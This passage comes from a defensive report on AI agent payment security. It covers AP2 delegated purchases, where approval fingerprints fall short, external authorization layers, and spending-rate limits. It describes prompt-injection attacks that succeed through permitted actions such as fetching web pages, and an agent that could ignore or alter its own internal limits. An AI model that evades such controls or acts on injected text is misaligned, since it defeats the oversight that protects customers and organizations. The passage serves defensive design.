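AP2 also has a mode for purchases while the customer is away. The customer approves limits in advance, such as a maximum price, and the agent then signs for a particular cart. AP2 recommends letting this permission expire as soon as the task allows. Merchants and payment companies can check that the purchase stays within the limits, but the customer never sees the final cart, so an agent that misreads a product page can still buy the wrong item at an acceptable price.

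Even when the customer is present, a correct fingerprint doesn't guarantee a clear display. Kodathala and colleagues found that AP2's sample approval window showed a name the merchant chose, while the signature covered an identification number. Two different merchants could therefore look the same to the customer.

A fingerprint also can't show that the content is right. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) notes that a signed cart does not prove that the customer wanted those items, and that the protection exists only where merchants have adopted it. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), fingerprints in an audit log can prove only that a record exists and that nobody has changed it, so an auditor still has to compare the text the model received with the page.

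Even showing the person the exact payment can't reveal what the agent failed to read, such as the words "already paid" in the earlier invoice example. None of the approval systems described here covers the text that led the agent to propose the action. A system could include a fingerprint of that text in the approval, but the person would still need to know that "already paid" was missing from the text.

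### Limits on what an agent may do

Each of these checks can fail, so an organization also needs limits that don't depend on anyone reading the file correctly. For example, a company could let its payment agent pay only accounts on a list of approved supplier accounts. If the wrong account in the invoice example is not on the list, the payment won't go through, even if the page check, the model and the employee all miss the error.

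The limits have to be outside the agent, since a misled agent could ignore or change limits inside it. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a separate computer that checks every action against the user's permissions. The authority for an action comes from the latest verified message from a person, not from text that the model has read. The agent refers to passwords by name instead of storing them, and gets access only after the separate computer has authorized the action.

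Limits can also apply to a series of actions. By default, the later system by Kodathala and colleagues asks for new approval after five actions or $200 in ten minutes, which stops an agent from splitting a large payment into small ones. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) goes further and proposes that an agent attach a mathematical proof that an action meets stated conditions. Such a proof could establish that a payment is below a limit, but it would cover only the conditions that somebody thought to write down.

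These measures reduce the damage from a misread file but don't make the agent's decisions correct. The attacks that still succeeded in 3% of the simulated cases all used actions the rules let the agent take without asking for permission, such as fetching a web page. An agent that misses the words "already paid" could also pay a listed supplier a normal amount a second time, and a spending limit would not prevent this.

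Limits on an agent's actions also don't help when the harm comes from an answer that a person trusts. Suppose a technician asks for a summary of Li's equipment manual, and the model leaves out the pressure limit because it never received the footer. The agent takes no action that software could block, and the technician sets the pressure by hand, which they are authorized to do. The technician could find the 80 psi limit by opening the manual, but many people ask for a summary because they don't want to read the whole document.
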